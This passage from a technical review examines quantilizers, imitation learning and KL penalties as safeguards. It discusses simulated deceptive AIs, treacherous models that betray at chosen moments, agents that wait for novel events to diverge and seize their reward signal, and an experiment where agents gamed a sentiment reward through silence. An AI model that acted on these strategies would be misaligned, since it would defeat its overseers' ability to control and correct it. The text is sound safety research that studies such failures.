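An imitator can also fail because it lacks the person's skill. jessicata gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle that a human and an AI can both solve, but by different methods. If the AI can't follow the human method, its imitation will usually get the puzzle wrong. Suppose it fills each of 50 empty cells correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves about one puzzle in 70,000. A quantilizer built on this imitation needs a q of about 1/70,000 to solve the puzzle reliably, which makes the cost bound about 70,000 times larger,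 even though the human would have solved the puzzle without any selection.

Replacing the strict cap with a milder penalty lets the AI solve the puzzle, but only by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than they are under γ̂. The AI then has little reason to solve it as a human would. This hardly matters in Sudoku, where any correct solution will do, but it matters for a business plan, where the human way of working may be what keeps the hidden cost low.

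The remedy jessicata mentions is "meeting halfway", in which the person also adapts by working in a way the AI can copy. For example, a Sudoku player could write down each deduction and use only simple rules. This requires a method that both can carry out, which may not exist for the most valuable tasks. Taylor and colleagues doubt that imitation will scale to work such as designing a new type of jet engine. To imitate an engineer, a system might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be much harder to learn than engineering itself.

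### Whose behaviour the model imitates

A prompted language model produces plenty of variety because the prompt leaves open who is writing. But this also means that γ̂ describes many possible authors instead of one trusted person. The training text includes fiction, boasting and bad advice, and Jermyn notes that a prompt about a good person is consistent with an author who merely believes they are good. Later training moves the model further from human behaviour. Sessa and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which developers train a model to predict text, fine-tune it on examples, and then use reinforcement learning to make its outputs score well with a reward model. After that last stage, matching the frequencies of human choices is no longer the model's main objective.

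Selecting for rare ability makes it more important to know whom the model is imitating. With a single sample, Jermyn expects roughly what a random good person would do, which is fairly safe but won't solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. With many samples, the best continuation may represent a capable biologist on the best day of their life, or a biologist more brilliant than any who has lived. It may also represent a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist, whose text could score highest because it shows the most skill.

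The cap on density ratios still applies to the selection step. If one continuation in a million comes from a simulated deceptive AI, best-of-1,000 sampling raises that to at most one in 1,000. Prompting for ability has no such limit, because a new prompt changes γ̂. Suppose the deceptive AI always shows superhuman skill, while simulated humans show it once in 100 million continuations. A prompt that restricted the model to superhuman work would then produce the deceptive AI about 99% of the time, even before selection. These invented figures illustrate why asking for a more capable author can be more dangerous than drawing more samples.

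Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, since whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replied that a quantilizer should instead be compared with an optimizer that has no generative model behind it. The quantilizer is meant to be safer than that optimizer when the training distribution is safe and mild selection is enough. Another commenter proposed raising the model's ability in small steps. Developers would repeatedly ask it for the work of a fairly good biologist and train it on the results, so that its standard of "fairly good" gradually rose. This might avoid a sudden jump from human authors to alien ones. Jermyn found the proposal only somewhat reassuring, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

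## Whether the cost bound survives errors in the learned model

The cost bound holds for any base distribution, so a quantilizer that samples from the learned distribution γ̂ has an expected hidden cost of at most 1/q times that of γ̂. But the expected hidden cost of γ̂ can be far higher than that of the true human distribution γ, even when γ̂ predicts human behavior very well.

### From the model's cost to the human cost

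Suppose the model never gives an action more than R times its human probability, so that γ̂(a) ≤ Rγ(a) for every action. The quantilizer's probability for an action is then at most Rγ(a)/q, and the original proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{R}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

With R = 2 and q = 0.1, the agent does at most 20 times the expected harm of a person. Only overestimates of an action's probability weaken the bound. Underestimates may deprive the agent of some useful options. If γ̂ gives any probability to an action that people never take, no finite R satisfies the condition.

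A more forgiving measure of error is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. Suppose this distance is at most ε and no action costs more than C. Replacing γ with γ̂ then moves at most ε of the probability, and each unit moved adds at most C to the expected cost. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c] + \varepsilon C}{q}.$$

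Selection multiplies the model's error ε as well as the human cost. Once q is as small as ε, the bound is at least the maximum cost C, so it is uninformative. If costs have no upper limit, there is no guarantee even when ε is tiny.

### A disaster that people never choose

Suppose people never take a certain disastrous action, but the learned model γ̂ gives it probability 0.001 and scales down the probabilities of all other actions slightly. If the proxy ranks the disastrous action first, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 always chooses it. The human cost is zero, so the original bound would also be zero.

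The error adds little to the training loss. A model that learns to predict human actions minimizes the average of −log γ̂(a) over actions that people took, and the avoidable part of that loss is the KL divergence from γ to γ̂. Here that divergence is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reverse divergence, from γ̂ to γ, is infinite because γ gives the disaster no probability, but developers can't measure it from demonstrations. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) makes the same point about robot-style control, where a developer without access to the expert's policy can calculate the divergence from expert to learner but not the reverse.

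Without selection, the same model would cause the disaster once in 1,000 decisions. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction. They defend only imitation, whereas a quantilizer also searches the imitator's distribution for high-scoring actions.

Developers could look for the disaster by sampling. If an unsafe output has probability p, the number of draws needed to see one with confidence τ is log(1 − τ)/log(1 − p), rounded up. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses this formula for language models. For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, it gives 2,995 draws, so about 3,000 samples with no disaster would rule out an error of this size. But an error a tenth as large would still give the quantilizer with q = 0.01 a 1% chance of disaster,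 and ruling that out would take about 30,000 samples.

Reviewers can save time by inspecting the quantilizer's proposed actions before anyone carries them out. The disaster makes up 10% of those proposals, so 29 clean ones give the same confidence as 2,995 clean samples from γ̂, although the computer must still generate a large batch for each proposal. Both tests require reviewers who can recognize the disaster, and the cost bound was attractive because it didn't require that. The result also applies only to the prompt tested, since p varies from prompt to prompt.

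### Small errors over long outputs

A language model writes a plan one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the plan is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose γ̂ overestimates the probability of each token in a harmful plan by 1%. Over 1,000 tokens, the density ratio R reaches 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and the bound at q = 0.1 becomes 210,000 times the human cost. To keep R below 2 for plans of this length, γ̂ could overestimate each token's probability by only about 0.07% on average.

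Mistakes can also lead an agent into situations that its training data doesn't cover. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reviews a classic result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations the demonstrator encounters, the bound on its errors over T steps is T²ε. A better training method reduces this to Tε if the agent can approximately recover from its mistakes. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, the two bounds are 10 errors and 0.01. Both bounds describe the imitator before a quantilizer selects among its actions, and the smaller one doesn't apply to the harms that worry designers most, because the agent can't recover from them.

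### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that these errors would remain dangerous even with an ideal learner, so better models and more data would not be enough. They study reward-maximizing agents rather than quantilizers, with a limit on each agent's KL divergence from an imitator.

The argument starts from the fact that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. An agent and the trusted human can both be close to the imitator while the agent is infinitely far from the human. The disaster with probability 0.001 is an example. An agent that copies γ̂ exactly has zero divergence from it, and γ has a divergence of only 0.001 from it, but the agent's divergence from γ is infinite because the agent sometimes causes the disaster and the human never does.

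The main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator. Its prior gives each model a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is that of the model's program in bits, so simpler models start with more weight. The imitator observes any number of trusted human actions and updates. Then an event E happens for the first time. The theorem states that, for any utility function U and any achievable value v below the optimum, some policy π scores more than v while its divergence from the imitator is at most about

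$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,p) \ \text{ bits}.$$

K is the length of the shortest program that computes the item in brackets, p is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code for a search and some bookkeeping. Neither the human's character nor the amount of training data appears in the formula.

The proof pairs every model of the human with a double that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the human follows π, a policy found by searching for high utility. Describing the double takes at most Δ more bits than describing the original, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. E has never happened before, so past data cannot have favoured either one. After E, the doubles together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's posterior probability. The imitator has never seen the human in such a situation,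 so it is right to allow that the human might follow π, but an optimizer can exploit this.

The agent can wait for a novel event rather than seek one out. It can imitate the human with almost no divergence until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then use all the divergence it is allowed. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned with an agent that could obtain permanently maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal. For such an agent, a policy that scores close to the maximum would be a catastrophe.

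More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the agent must wait for more complicated ones. This happens extremely slowly. Reaching step T is always a new event, and its complexity is roughly that of the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions, so a simple new event can still occur very late. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

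### Whether the argument reaches quantilizers

The theorem is about KL divergence, but its proof also limits the largest density ratio, which is what a quantilizer caps. For every sequence of actions after E,

$$\hat\gamma(\text{sequence}) \;>\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(\text{sequence}).$$

The density ratio of π to γ̂ therefore never exceeds 2^Δ, so π also satisfies a quantilizer's cap if q is at most 2^(−Δ). A quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any strategy under its cap, so one that quantilizes whole courses of action at such a q must do at least as well as π. This is an inference from the proof, and Cohen and colleagues don't state it.

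The cap protects much better than a KL limit when selection is weaker. Suppose Δ is 20 bits and the imitator gives π's actions a total probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million. An agent with a KL limit of 10 bits can follow π half the time and imitate the human otherwise, because the divergence averages over the two policies. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−10), whose divergence is also at most 10 bits, can raise the probability of those actions only to about one in 1,000. A realistic Δ would be much larger than 20 bits, since a program that searches for good policies takes more than 20 bits to write. This construction alone would then be dangerous only for extremely small q. But it sets a minimum for the probability that γ̂ gives to dangerous behaviour, and a real model may give it much more.

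Limiting total variation distance would be worse than either. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its utility function, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could move 1% of its probability to a disaster the human never chooses.

### The silent teacher

To see whether language models leave similar gaps, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The student was Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model not fine-tuned for chat. A separate model rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, and its architecture prevented it from exceeding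 that budget. Training ran for 6 million steps. The researchers did three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. They used most of their budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. The agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently.

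GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better teacher:

| Comparison | First judged better | Second judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 82.3% |

Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the divergence per token, but the 20-nat agents gave empty replies more often and the other agents gave them about as often as before. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

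A density ratio of e^10 is about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of it, as the lack of a triangle inequality for KL divergence allows. The researchers didn't measure the agent's distance from human behaviour directly. Silence was also simple in itself, so the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. A quantilizer could reach 10 nats only with a q of about one in 22,000 or less, and 20 nats only with a q of about one in 485 million or less. The experiment is good evidence that optimizers can exploit a language model's readiness to continue a simple pattern, but it used much stronger selection than a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

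### An imitator that underestimates

Since only overestimates break the bound, a natural remedy is a *pessimistic imitator*, which deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. The version in Cohen and colleagues' 2022 paper keeps a set of leading models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to act.

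If the true model of the human has prior weight w and the designers choose α below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in the leading set forever. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so it gives zero probability to any action the human would never take.

A quantilizer can use these reduced probabilities without rescaling them. If they sum to at least q, it takes the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities total q and divides by q. Each action's probability is then at most γ(a)/q, which restores the original bound with R = 1. Neither paper analyses quantilizers, but this bound follows from the reduced probabilities being underestimates. If the sum is less than q, the agent has to ask for help with the remainder.

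Errors still compound over long plans, but they now make the agent less useful rather than less safe. If the leading models agree on 99% of the probability at each of 1,000 tokens, the probabilities of complete plans sum to about 0.00004. An agent with q = 0.01 would then have to ask for help more than 99% of the time.

The 2022 paper proves that requests for help become rarer. The expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities, over all time, is at most

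$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. This is finite, so the probability of a request tends to zero, but the bound can be enormous. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it would allow the agent to ask at every step for more than 10^19 steps. A toy simulation went much better. An imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

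The assumptions are harder to meet outside a simulation. The true human policy must be among the candidates, and the designers must estimate its prior weight to choose α. When *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how many requests the imitator would need. If many candidate models predict the human perfectly until some moment, different for each model, and then predict something harmful, the imitator may need a separate request to eliminate each one. Christiano thought that an accurate model of the human might take 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one, which would allow for about 10^30 such treacherous models.

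The reply was that a treacherous model should be longer, because it has to decide when to betray as well as predict the human. Many treacherous models would also choose the same important moments to betray, so a single request could expose them all. Christiano answered that a competent treacherous model would avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a request. He also expected efficient learners to run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many would multiply the computation needed for every decision. Nobody has shown how to run the full method at practical scale. The 2024 paper suggests a collection of separately trained models as a possible approximation, but it expresses reluctance to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant hypothesis.

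### Later work on agreement and asking for help

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical algorithm related to the pessimistic imitator. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't need to know which. In each round it draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains. The probability that it produces an output in any given unsafe set is then at most R times the average probability of that set under the s safest models. A quantilizer that used the algorithm's output distribution as its base, and treated abstention as a request for help, would have a cost bound of R/q times the average cost of those models.

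How often the algorithm answers depends on how much the safe models overlap. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, it abstains after R rounds with probability at most 0.9^R, so 44 rounds are enough to answer 99% of the time. Kalai and colleagues tested it on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned one of those images, and by R = 4 it had stopped abstaining. The test was easy, because the corrupted source gave all its probability to its own image. For long texts, the overlap between ordinary language models may be exponentially small. The guarantee is also relative to the safe models, so it doesn't help if they share a mistaken view of what people do.

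*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this positive result to agents that must also earn reward. The agent transfers what it learns between similar situations, and both its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of requests tend to zero. The bound on the average shortfall can shrink very slowly when situations differ in many ways. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the bound requires about four million times as many steps.

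### KL penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models already use something like a quantilizer. In reinforcement learning, they often use jessicata's objective with the KL penalty (α = 1), taking the model they started with as γ̂. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to γ̂(a)e^(U(a)/λ). Unlike a quantilizer, it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the disaster with probability 0.001 scores 10 and everything else scores 0. This policy chooses the disaster 96% of the time with λ = 1 and 13% of the time with λ = 2. Doubling every score would bring the figure for λ = 2 back up to 96%.

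Some developers also periodically replace the reference model with the model currently in training, so small changes can compound. If an action's probability doubles before each replacement, then after ten replacements it is 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start.

Not all cutting-edge language models still have this kind of penalty, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they all did. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks where fixed rules determine the reward, such as checking the final answer to a math problem. The penalty slows training and may not improve results. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it is riskier when a learned reward model or another language model does the scoring. In their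 experiments, a method that steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward worked better than a KL penalty.

Another option is to make the score pessimistic instead of the base distribution. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved models trained on an ordinary reward model. Models trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from their starting point. This method relies on the score being accurate for unfamiliar actions, which is the assumption quantilizers were meant to avoid.

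In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which an automatic checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They find that such a penalty, if it depends only on the model and the checker, can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because nothing in the training record distinguishes accepted errors from correct answers. They overcome this limit by auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their language-model experiment, accepted errors fell and correct answers increased.
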